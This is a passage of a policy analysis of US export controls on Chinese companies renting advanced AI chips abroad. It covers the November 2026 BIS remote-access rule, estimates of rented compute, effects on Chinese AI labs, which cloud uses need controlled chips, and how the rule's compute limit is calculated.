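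Experts disagree about how much the listing changes. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, pointed out that BIS left out a designation that extends the license requirement to more foreign-made goods, and Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already covers them, but the listing still matters because Megaspeed's license applications now face a presumption of denial.

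The Megaspeed affair is a weaker argument for restricting rentals than its fame suggests, because if Megaspeed smuggled chips into China, it broke controls that were already in force. The stronger argument is that a rental business can provide cover for smuggling. It gives a buyer a plausible reason to order billions of dollars' worth of chips for Southeast Asia, and officials who don't know who uses a data center will find it harder to notice that some of the chips are missing.

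### How much of China's computing power is rented

Public estimates are rough because the cloud providers don't publish the figures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that none of the four major American providers, when asked, would say even roughly what share of their computing power served companies with headquarters in China. Researchers have to work from press reports, company filings and tender documents. They usually count chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by the H100's.

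King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent at least 670,000 and at most about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from reported deals, and King thinks the truth is probably near it if the reports are accurate. The upper bound assumes that Chinese companies rent every chip on the market. To calculate it, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 and subtracted, among other things, sales to China, sales to companies that don't provide cloud services, and the chips American AI labs use.

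ChinaTalk's estimate of April 2026 began with known projects. The writer gave each a range of possible sizes, added an allowance for undiscovered ones, and had a computer repeatedly draw values from these ranges. The middle result was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents. A colleague separately estimated China's total computing power from the needs of its AI models and also got 2.8 million, though ChinaTalk admits that this method involved much guesswork and that both totals could be wrong. The match supports only the total and gives little evidence of how much of it China rents.

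In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access would supply 24 percent of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31 percent by the end of 2027, with about three-quarters of it in Southeast Asia. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports these percentages, and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the chip counts behind them.

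| Estimate | Rented (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6 to 1.8 million) | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | More than a third |
| King, May 2026 | 0.67 to 9 million | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | About 1 million | 4.6 million | 24 percent |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 31 percent |
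| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million in clusters big enough for frontier training | Not stated | About a fifth of all computing power, a third of what is usable for frontier training |

The middle estimates for 2026 are all about a million rented H100-equivalents. Estimates of the rented share vary much more, mainly because researchers disagree about how many chips China has at home. ChinaTalk cut its estimate of the share from more than a third to a fifth without finding fewer rented chips. The agreement on a million is weaker evidence than it seems, because King and ChinaTalk both relied on data from the research group Epoch AI and on press reports of some of the same deals.

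The estimates may also include chips that Chinese companies own abroad. During the year of confusion over the Diffusion Rule, Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries may have bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, according to a supply-chain source cited in Tolomia's *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026). Smuggling may be on a similar scale to renting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Rented chips are easier to find. ChinaTalk reports that three data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants.

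### What the rented chips are worth to Chinese developers

A million chips matter more if Chinese developers use them for major work. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained parts of their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to Financial Times sources cited in Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. The sources said the companies had been shifting abroad since April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. This timing is good evidence that companies rent chips as a substitute for buying them.

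Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, as Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports. The companies could not lawfully have bought such chips for use in China, but his finding doesn't show whether they rented them or got them from smugglers.

The delay in sending signals between China and a distant data center doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle to large training runs on rented chips. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center, and the developer can send the training data ahead, in suitcases if necessary. In April ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips were much use for these runs because of the delay. By November it was treating them as more useful for frontier training than the chips China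 makes itself, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters.

The harm to Chinese AI from losing rented chips is harder to estimate. The most specific evidence concerns Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. It released major versions in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap between releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The person thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to the middle of 2027, and said that chips available in China couldn't make up the shortfall. Moonshot had also scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

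This is one unnamed person's account of an internal worst-case forecast. Moonshot is also more exposed than most Chinese developers because it and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). DeepSeek stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans and, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, is training its next flagship on Chinese chips from Huawei. But Huawei planned to make only about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far below demand.

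Other companies have described similar problems. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the company's training timelines, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reports. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that shortages of computing power had already slowed their research repeatedly over the past year. In November DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free up chips for training. The shortage seems to matter much less to companies that build applications on other people's models. The founder of one such company told AFP that the effect on these companies had been minimal because very few train their own models, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

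A common objection is that China has done well with few chips. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that now focuses heavily on AI, says researchers would expect a gap of about 13 months from computing power alone. It attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, as much as having four times as many chips would. Ideas also spread through published research, gossip and job changes. For example, Epoch AI notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

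Computing power limits progress, but a follower can get by with much less of it than a leader. This makes it hard to tell what the November rule has done so far. Zhipu (also called Z.AI) missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation, one of Reuters' sources said. The rule took effect only that month, so it can't explain much of the delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that obstacles to distillation affect updates to existing models fairly soon, while limits on remote computing have a major effect on the big training runs behind new flagships. If he is right, release dates in 2027 will be a much better test of the rule.

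ChinaTalk estimates that each additional ten percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half of the rented power would delay it by five to six months. But the delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter, since developers can still distill, copy or steal. The estimate also depends heavily on how much of the rented power the rule reaches, which ChinaTalk calls the largest unknown in its model.

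### Whether the benefits reach the armed forces

BIS links the rule to fears that rented computing power could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, aid cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset military balances, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). These fears are about what might happen and don't show that anyone has used rented chips in this way.

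The rentals described above appear to be mostly commercial. INF Tech's stated uses were finance and science, ByteDance wanted its chips for research and product development, and Moonshot trains models for a public chatbot. Some of these companies have suspected military ties. Tencent and Alibaba, for example, are both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But the listing is a judgment about the company and doesn't show how Tencent uses a server in Japan.

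The Chinese military would also have good reason not to rent chips directly. Training a targeting system in a foreign data center would put secret data on machines that other people control, perhaps within reach of US intelligence. A lack of reports of the military renting chips therefore isn't very reassuring, because it is more likely to use an indirect route. A company trains a general-purpose model abroad and brings the weights home, and the military runs the model on chips inside China. In many cases the military wouldn't have to ask the company, since most Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download. Tan writes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still require physical access to chips, but that the cloud is more than sufficient for training.

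This makes it quite plausible that rented chips help the Chinese military, but also suggests that they help only modestly. The armed forces would get a better general-purpose model some months earlier, and without rented chips they could download other countries' open models while they waited. How much that helps depends on how quickly they can put a new model to use, and there is little evidence here about that. Cyberattacks are a more immediate worry, because a commercial model that is very good at writing software may be able to help an attacker without any military adaptation.

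Some supporters of restriction make a commercial argument rather than a military one. As Tan describes it, Chinese companies are using American chips to catch up with American AI developers and take their customers. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers and so has a stake in the outcome, has published two scenarios for 2028. In the one it hopes to avoid, Washington leaves loopholes that give China access to computing power, and Chinese firms catch up. The evidence for the commercial argument is much better than for the military one, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot do use rented chips to build competing products. But BIS justifies the rule as a way to keep AI out of weapons, which is a different aim from protecting American companies from competition.

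### Whether renting is safer than selling

Even someone who accepts the whole case for restriction might prefer renting chips to selling them, since a provider can see which account is using a chip and close that account. Tan adds that rentals may help US intelligence agencies follow Chinese AI development, because US law lets them collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers. Rentals also let Washington threaten to cut off Chinese customers in a crisis. It can cut them off only once, so on this view it should save the threat for when it matters most.

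In practice, providers see less than this suggests. Tan acknowledges that they generally say they don't monitor what customers run, although they technically could. King has found no sign that they tell the US government how much Chinese companies rent, if they track it at all. Closing an account also comes too late once the customer has downloaded the model's weights. The power to collect intelligence from American providers is less useful when a foreign company in Johor is renting out the chips, and Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries for this reason.

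The argument is therefore strongest for American providers with data centers in the United States, the same providers that the November rule does not restrict. BIS also keeps some threat of a cutoff, because case-by-case review lets it approve some rentals and hold back others as relations with China change.

Supporters of restriction can also reply that the comparison with selling is irrelevant because Washington doesn't allow the sale of B200s to Chinese companies. A company that can't rent them should have to do without, unless it turns to smugglers. That is a fair answer for the newest chips, but the government treats older ones differently. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments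 to China. Still, the government was willing on paper to let Tencent own 150,000 advanced chips, while the November rule requires a data center in Malaysia to get a license before letting Tencent use 758 H200s.

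## Which cloud uses are harmless, and whether they stay so

Whether an ordinary cloud service could support a rival's AI program depends mostly on the service's hardware. Tan names streaming, company storage and business software as uses that policymakers may want to leave unrestricted, and suggests restricting only chips more powerful than such services require. That would work well for a web shop or a payroll system, but less well for cloud gaming, product recommendations and chatbots, which often run on the same chips that governments want to control.

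### Uses that need no AI chips

**File storage and backup.** A customer couldn't train a model on storage alone, even with ten thousand times as much as the Shenzhen retailer has. Storage is some help to a developer that has AI chips elsewhere and needs a place for its training data, but disks are cheap and China has plenty of them.

Storage raises one small problem under the November 2026 rule, because BIS adds up a customer's AI chips across "linked" data centers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), these include sites that replicate data "as a unified whole". Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Norway and 400 in Ireland, and each site keeps a backup of the other's files. Each group is well under the limit of 12 million TPP, but together they come to about 12.7 million. Copying backups probably isn't enough to make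 two sites a unified whole, but a cautious provider might not be sure.

**Websites and databases** need ordinary processors and a lot of memory. A server processor without special circuits for AI might do 5 trillion operations per second. A thousand of them running at peak speed would take about 40 years to finish the training run that a thousand H100s finish in 74 days. Some newer processors have these circuits and would be much faster, but still much slower than an AI chip. A customer could use its web servers to clean up training data, but it could also do that on office computers.

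**Multiplayer game servers.** In most online games, the player's console or PC draws the picture. The server tracks what the players share, such as their positions and whether a shot hit, and updates it many times a second on ordinary processors. A Chinese games company with millions of European players may rent many of these servers, and it has to rent them near the players because they would notice the delay if the game ran in Shenzhen.

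**Business software.** Email, payroll and accounting run on ordinary processors, and the supplier decides what the machines do. Many suppliers now include AI assistants that summarize documents or draft replies. These assistants do use AI chips, but the customer can only send them text and read what they return.

Apart from those assistants, all of this falls outside the November rule, no matter how much a customer rents, because BIS counts only chips and equipment in its controlled categories.

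### Uses that may need them

**Cloud gaming** differs from hosting multiplayer games because the provider's computers draw the graphics. The player's button presses go to a data center, where a graphics chip draws each frame, perhaps 60 a second, and the server sends the frames back as compressed video. The player can therefore use a cheap laptop or a television, but the provider needs a powerful graphics chip for every player or every few players.

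Graphics chips can do AI arithmetic, but gaming cards are poor at training large models because they have little memory and slow links to one another. The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has 24 gigabytes, so just holding the model would take six cards, and training needs several times more memory. A gaming cluster is more useful for adjusting small models or running finished ones. It also has spare capacity overnight, when far fewer people play than in the evening.

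**Film rendering** means calculating how light bounces around a scene, frame by frame. One frame can take hours, but each machine can work on a different frame, so the machines hardly need to communicate. Studios use ordinary processors or graphics cards. The H100 is a bad choice because it lacks the ray-tracing circuits that speed up rendering on Nvidia's graphics cards, so a cloud provider would have reason to question a studio that asks for a thousand H100s to render a cartoon. However, a studio that generates footage with an AI model is running inference and can use H100s.

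**Recommender systems** usually use a quick filter to pick a few hundred products or videos out of millions, then a larger model to score each one for the user. A small shop can do this on ordinary processors, but the biggest shopping and video platforms use AI chips and keep retraining their models as people click. Running these large systems is therefore already a kind of AI training, and a customer that controls the servers can load a language model onto them instead. BIS nonetheless exempts some commercial recommender systems from the new license requirement.

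A retailer's **customer-service chatbot** needs AI chips, but the risk depends on what the retailer rents. If it pays for answers from the provider's model, it can't train anything large. If it rents the chips and runs its own model, it can switch them to training. ChinaTalk points out that the November rule's limit is low enough to catch large inference operations as well as training. Even at a tenth of peak speed, 757 H100s, the most that fit under the limit, could produce almost four million 500-token answers an hour. No clothing retailer needs that many, but a popular general-purpose chatbot could need more.

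**Scientific computing** is the easiest use to convert to AI training. A weather forecast divides the atmosphere into small boxes and repeatedly calculates how each box affects its neighbors, so the chips have to exchange results constantly, as they do when training a large model. Some of this work runs on ordinary processors, and some runs on H100s joined by fast networks, the same setup an AI developer wants. Scientific computing can also be dangerous without being converted. A program that calculates the flow of air around an airliner may need only modest changes to do the same for a missile, and BIS justified its chip controls partly by China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

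The table assumes that customers rent what the job needs and no more.

| Use | Usual hardware | Controlled chips? | Could the customer train a large model on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File storage and backup | Disks | No | No |
| Websites and databases | Ordinary processors | No | Not in a useful time |
| Multiplayer game servers | Ordinary processors | No | Not in a useful time |
| Business software | Ordinary processors, plus AI chips for assistants | Only for assistants | No, the supplier controls the machines |
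| Cloud gaming | Graphics chips | Sometimes | With difficulty |
| Film rendering | Ordinary processors or graphics chips | Sometimes | With difficulty |
| Recommendation | Ordinary processors for small shops, AI chips for large platforms | Often | Yes, with enough AI chips |
| Chatbot bought as a service | AI chips | Yes | No, the provider controls the machines |
| Chatbot on rented chips | AI chips | Yes | Yes, with enough chips and fast links |
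| Scientific computing | Ordinary processors or AI chips, with fast links | Often | Yes, if it uses AI chips |

### How a gaming card became a controlled chip

The October 2022 controls covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. They did not cover Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale that month, because it was fast only at arithmetic. Nvidia then made two AI chips with slower links for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, which the controls did not cover either. BIS concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training AI models, and in October 2023 it dropped the test of link speed. This was a reasonable response to the A800 and H800, but it removed one of the clearest ways to tell a gaming card from a chip built for large-scale training.

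Under the 2023 test, a chip falls into the top controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800. It also does so if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining many small data-center chips to get the power of a few large ones. The RTX 4090 can do 660.6 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, with multiplications and additions counted separately, so its score is

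660.6 × 8 = 5,285

In a filing on the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) listed the RTX 4090, along with the A100 and H100, among the products the new licensing requirements covered.

BIS tried to spare gamers by excluding chips that score below 4,800 and are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Without this exclusion, the density test would have covered cheaper gaming cards too. The RTX 4080, for example, scores only about 3,100, but its chip is only about 379 square millimeters, so its density is about 8.2.

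The RTX 4090 scored too high for the exclusion, but BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing for cards like it. An exporter that wants to ship such a card to China must notify BIS and wait 25 days, and can then ship without a license if the government doesn't object. The exception doesn't cover military users or uses. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes it as a notification requirement for "a small number of high-end gaming chips". BIS later clarified in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* that computers containing these chips, such as gaming PCs, also require notification.

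The government was evidently more worried about other products than about the RTX 4090. On October 23, 2023, it told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The products Nvidia named in response did not include that card.

Nvidia then designed the RTX 4090D, which has about 11 percent fewer processing cores and scores about 4,700. That score was low enough for the exclusion, so Nvidia could still ship the card to China, as PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* reported. The 11 percent reduction probably made little difference to any AI program.

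The exclusion depends on what the manufacturer designed and advertised a chip for, so a gaming card remains excluded even if someone installs it in a data center. Nvidia's L40, a data-center card for graphics and AI, is based on the same chip design as the RTX 4090D and scores only about 2,900. BIS controls the L40 under its lower class for weaker data-center chips but does not control the faster 4090D.

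These distinctions now matter for cloud gaming. Suppose a Chinese games company rents graphics cards from a provider in Poland to stream its games to players in Europe. With RTX 4090s, it would exceed the limit in the November 2026 rule at 2,271 cards. The notification procedure wouldn't help because, according to National Law Review, no license exceptions apply to the new data center control. With L40s, it would exceed the limit at 4,144 cards. With RTX 4090Ds, it would never exceed the limit because BIS doesn't count them, although 4,000 of them have a higher peak 16-bit speed than 1,000 H100s. Their small memories and slow links make this less of a concern than the peak speed suggests, but the provider still has an incentive to choose cards by whether BIS counts them rather than by what they can do.

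### A harmless use, a harmless customer and harmless hardware

People who call a cloud service harmless may mean that the work is harmless, such as ranking coats, or that the customer is, such as a clothing retailer with no military connections. They may also mean that the hardware is harmless, such as a disk, because nobody can train a large model on it, whatever they intend.

Of the hardware, the customer's identity and the use, only the hardware can be relied on to stay harmless without supervision, because a Disk does not turn into something else. A drone manufacturer may buy the retailer, and a server that ranks coats today may train a language model tomorrow. A provider that relies on the customer's identity therefore has to recheck it periodically, and one that relies on the use has to find a way to know what its machines are doing.

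The distinction also explains why two rules can restrict very different things. In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, set out two possible goals for cloud controls. The first, in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, was to control services that give users in China access to restricted chips. This would affect the retailer's coat predictor, though both the retailer and its work are harmless. The second, described in another CSET article, was to stop American providers from offering "any cloud computing service" in support of China's military, security or intelligence services. This would not affect the coat predictor, but it would cover an army's email and file storage. There is a case for restricting those too, because they are useful to the army, but they have little to do with AI chips.

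Tencent is a much harder case than the retailer. It is one of the world's largest games companies, but it also develops AI models and is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If it rents ordinary servers in Frankfurt for a multiplayer game, the use and the hardware are harmless, and only the customer is in question. If it rents graphics cards to stream the game, the hardware is in question too. If it rents B200s, as it has reportedly done through a Japanese provider, whether the rental is harmless depends on what Tencent does with them.

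Tencent also sells cloud services. It might use a server rented from another provider to serve its own players, train its own models or supply one of its thousands of customers, and the original provider may not know which. Nobody can say that Tencent is a harmless customer without knowing something about its customers as well.

American officials haven't treated Tencent consistently. The Commerce Department approved the chip sales to Tencent that Lau and colleagues reported, despite the Pentagon's listing. Under the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register, such sales could not breach the controls on military users and uses. The two decisions are consistent if Commerce was judging what Tencent would do with particular chips and the Pentagon was judging the company as a whole. But judging sales by their intended use requires confidence that a company with suspected military ties will keep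 its civilian chips for civilian work. BIS itself wrote in 2023 that China's policy of military-civil fusion had made it much harder to identify transactions that would be "only for civil end uses".

I would let Tencent rent the Frankfurt game servers but be careful with the B200s. Tencent can't do much damage with the game servers even if the worst suspicions about it are true.

### Whether harmless rentals free up chips for other work

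A more troubling objection to leaving harmless uses alone applies even if the provider knows exactly what its machines are doing and the customer never lies. Economists raise a similar problem about foreign aid. A donor pays for a school that the government would have built anyway, and the government spends the money it saved on tanks, even though every receipt correctly shows that the donor paid for a school.

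Suppose a Chinese company has 10,000 AI chips at home and uses 4,000 to recommend videos and 6,000 to train models. It rents the equivalent of 4,000 chips in Malaysia and moves the recommendation work there. The Malaysian provider sees only the recommendation work, but the company can now use all 10,000 chips at home for training, two-thirds more than before.

For a harmless rental to help military or frontier AI work in this way, several things have to be true:

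1. The harmless work uses AI chips.
2. Without the rental, it would have run on chips in China.
3. The freed chips are suitable for the more worrying work.
4. The owner uses them for that work, or lets somebody else do so.
5. A shortage of chips was what had been holding that work back.

Most ordinary cloud services don't meet the first condition, because moving a website or a multiplayer game abroad frees ordinary processors, which China isn't short of. So the argument gives no reason to restrict storage, web hosting or most business software. It applies mainly to recommendation, inference and some scientific computing.

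The second fails for much of the rest. A company that serves shoppers or players in Europe would often want its machines there anyway, to reduce delay. Work for users inside China is a more likely candidate to move, but Chinese law restricts sending large amounts of personal data abroad, and recommendation systems depend on that data. Chatbots can tolerate more delay than games, so they are perhaps the easiest to move, if the law allows it.

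On the third condition, the evidence from before the November rule mostly points the other way. Alibaba and ByteDance moved part of the training of their latest language models to Southeast Asia, as Jacobs reported, rather than the harmless work. That makes sense if the best chips are abroad. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, China's leading developers have continued to rely on Nvidia chips for their flagship models, especially in the intensive early stages of training. Huawei chips that are no longer needed for video recommendations may not be much use for that.

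This could change fairly soon. People familiar with DeepSeek's training run on Huawei chips told the Journal that, if it succeeds, it will show that Chinese chips can train frontier models at large scale. Analysts cited by VOA think Huawei's systems may partly fill the gap by 2027. Some companies, including DeepSeek, also have Nvidia chips in China. Under the November rule, a company that needs a license to train models abroad but not to run an exempt recommender system there has a new reason to send its recommendation work to Malaysia and keep its best domestic chips for training. The earlier pattern is therefore weaker evidence of what companies will do from now on.

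The fourth condition is easier to believe for frontier AI than for the military. ByteDance both recommends videos and trains language models, so it can decide on its own to move chips from one to the other. For the military to benefit directly, the company must do military work, rent chips to the military or give them up. Any of these is possible, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that verifying how anyone in China uses chips is very difficult, because owners can redirect them after import and military-civil fusion blurs the boundary between commercial and military work. But that difficulty isn't evidence of how often companies do any of these things.

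I think the fifth condition is the weakest point in the military version of the argument. If the Chinese government considers a military project important, it can presumably get chips for it ahead of a company that wants to recommend videos. Extra chips would then go to whatever was next in the queue, more likely another commercial model than a weapons program. The argument fits frontier developers better, since engineers at several of them say that shortages of computing power have slowed their research.

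The effect is also limited, because a company can't free more computing power at home than it rents abroad. If rented chips supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, as ChinaTalk estimates, then chips in China supply the other four-fifths. Even if every rented chip had taken over work from a chip in China, the freed capacity would be a quarter of what China has at home. The real figure must be far lower, because much of the rented capacity goes to training, but it could grow if companies could rent without limit for approved purposes.

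The argument therefore gives some reason to limit how many AI chips a restricted company can rent, even for innocent work, and to be wary of exempting recommendation systems without a limit. It gives very little reason to worry about the retailer, because renting eight H100s would free at most that much computing power in Shenzhen.

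## Drawing the line by amount of computing power

If large rentals can free up chips for other work even when they are innocent, the obvious remedy is to limit their size. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built its November 2026 rule around such a limit. Under section 744.24, a data center abroad can give restricted-country companies access to as much as 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. Anyone who knowingly supplies or repurposes chips to provide more than that needs a license. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the rule, states that the aim is to deny these companies enough computing power for the "training or running of advanced SI models". The limit suits that aim well when one customer rents a very large cluster. But BIS left it unclear whose chips to add together, which matters a great deal to small customers like the Shenzhen retailer.

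### What the limit means in chips

BIS did not translate the number into hardware. Lawyers writing in National Law Review did so, with these results:

| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
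| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The retailer's eight H100s use about 1 percent of the limit, while the cluster that ByteDance planned to rent in Malaysia would be 108 times the limit.

Groups of chips with similar total scores can differ considerably in performance. The H200 has the same score as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so 757 H200s are a good deal better at running large models than 757 H100s. The B300 scores 50% higher than the B200 only because it is faster with 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, which developers often use for training, the two chips are about equally fast. A customer training at 16 bits would therefore get about a third less work out of 223 B300s than out of 334 B200s, although both groups are just over the limit.

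### What a customer could train at the limit

At peak speed, 758 H100s do about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Real training runs are slower. Meta reported using 38 to 43 percent of peak speed when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the cluster would do

758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

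In a full year it would do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just under the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission uses 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

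The next table shows how long some well-known training runs would take on 758 H100s and on ByteDance's planned cluster, both at 40 percent of peak speed. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is based on a rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, with 37 billion weights used for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

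| Training run | Operations | 758 H100s | 36,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sign of a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 4 days | 51 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months | 28 hours |
| EU line for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 13 months | 4 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years | 2 weeks |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years | 6 months |

So a customer just under the limit could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open models of its time, in about four months. It could not train anything like Grok 4, and the leading models of late 2026 may well have taken more computing power than Grok 4 did. These times cover only the final training run. Developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments and failed attempts, so the limit is tighter than it looks. But developers who train partly with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did, can train considerably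 faster.

BIS could have set the limit higher if it wanted only to stop frontier training. ChinaTalk calls 760 H100s a very small cluster. In its model of Chinese computing power, it counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for frontier training, and 2,000 H100s would be 2.6 times the limit. But BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, which takes fewer chips at a time. A low limit also leaves a margin for error, since a customer that understates its needs by half will still be far from a frontier cluster.

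### Earlier limits on quantity

One of several quantity limits in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, let exporters ship up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips per calendar year to each final recipient without a license, according to Mondaq. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new limit. Unlike the new limit, which doesn't grow with time, the allowance renewed every January, so a recipient that used all of it each year could have owned about 5,100 H100s after three years.

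WilmerHale called the new limit "notably low" for this reason and expected it to affect more companies than the old allowance would have. The comparison is a little unfair to BIS, because the allowance was for chips that companies in other countries could buy. China and the other arms-embargoed countries were to have no access, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). The new limit applies to what companies from those countries can rent. A government would naturally trust an Indian hospital with more chips than a Chinese AI developer, but the new limit applies equally to a Chinese hospital and a Chinese AI developer.

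The Diffusion Rule also limited computing power by country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed describe a middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, where companies without special approval had to share a national cap. The cap was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. An approved company could install more than six times as much as the rest of its country combined. The law firm warned that this would start a race for the available quota. One company's large order could have used up the quota that others needed for small orders. The same problem may return on a smaller scale under the new rule if BIS counts a data center's restricted customers together.

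The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed the most trusted operators to place no more than 25 percent of their aggregate TPP outside the United States and certain allied countries. Unlike a fixed amount, a percentage doesn't go out of date when chips improve, but it is a poor measure of danger, since a quarter of a giant company's chips may be enough to train a frontier model. The test of whether one customer uses more than half of a data center, which BIS says has applied since 2023, has the same weakness.

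In May 2025 BIS tried another measure, electrical power, when it told exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. An H100 takes roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 10 megawatts could run about 7,000 of them, around nine times the new limit. Electrical power is easier to check from outside than the number of chips because a power connection is hard to hide. But the 10-megawatt figure was a warning sign for the whole building and didn't show who was using the chips.

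### Adding up linked data centers

BIS applies the limit across "linked data centers" because a limit on each building would be easy to avoid. A provider could put 700 of a customer's H100s in each of ten buildings, connect the buildings with fast cables and let the customer use all 7,000. Legal 500 quotes the definition, which covers sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The link can be digital as well as physical, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes, so the sites need not be near each other or be joined by a dedicated cable.

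The definition, as Legal 500 quotes it, joins its three requirements with "and", so sites must meet all three to count as linked. Katten's paraphrase uses "or", which would suggest that copying each other's files is enough. Under the quoted wording, two data centers that store each other's backups but run their customers' work separately would probably count separately.

Large cloud companies have more reason for concern, because they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between sites to keep their services running when one site fails. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) warns that a distributed cloud can count as a single pool. The definition depends on what the sites can do together, so a provider that runs twenty sites this way may have to add up rentals in Norway, Japan and Chile, even if no customer uses more than one of them.

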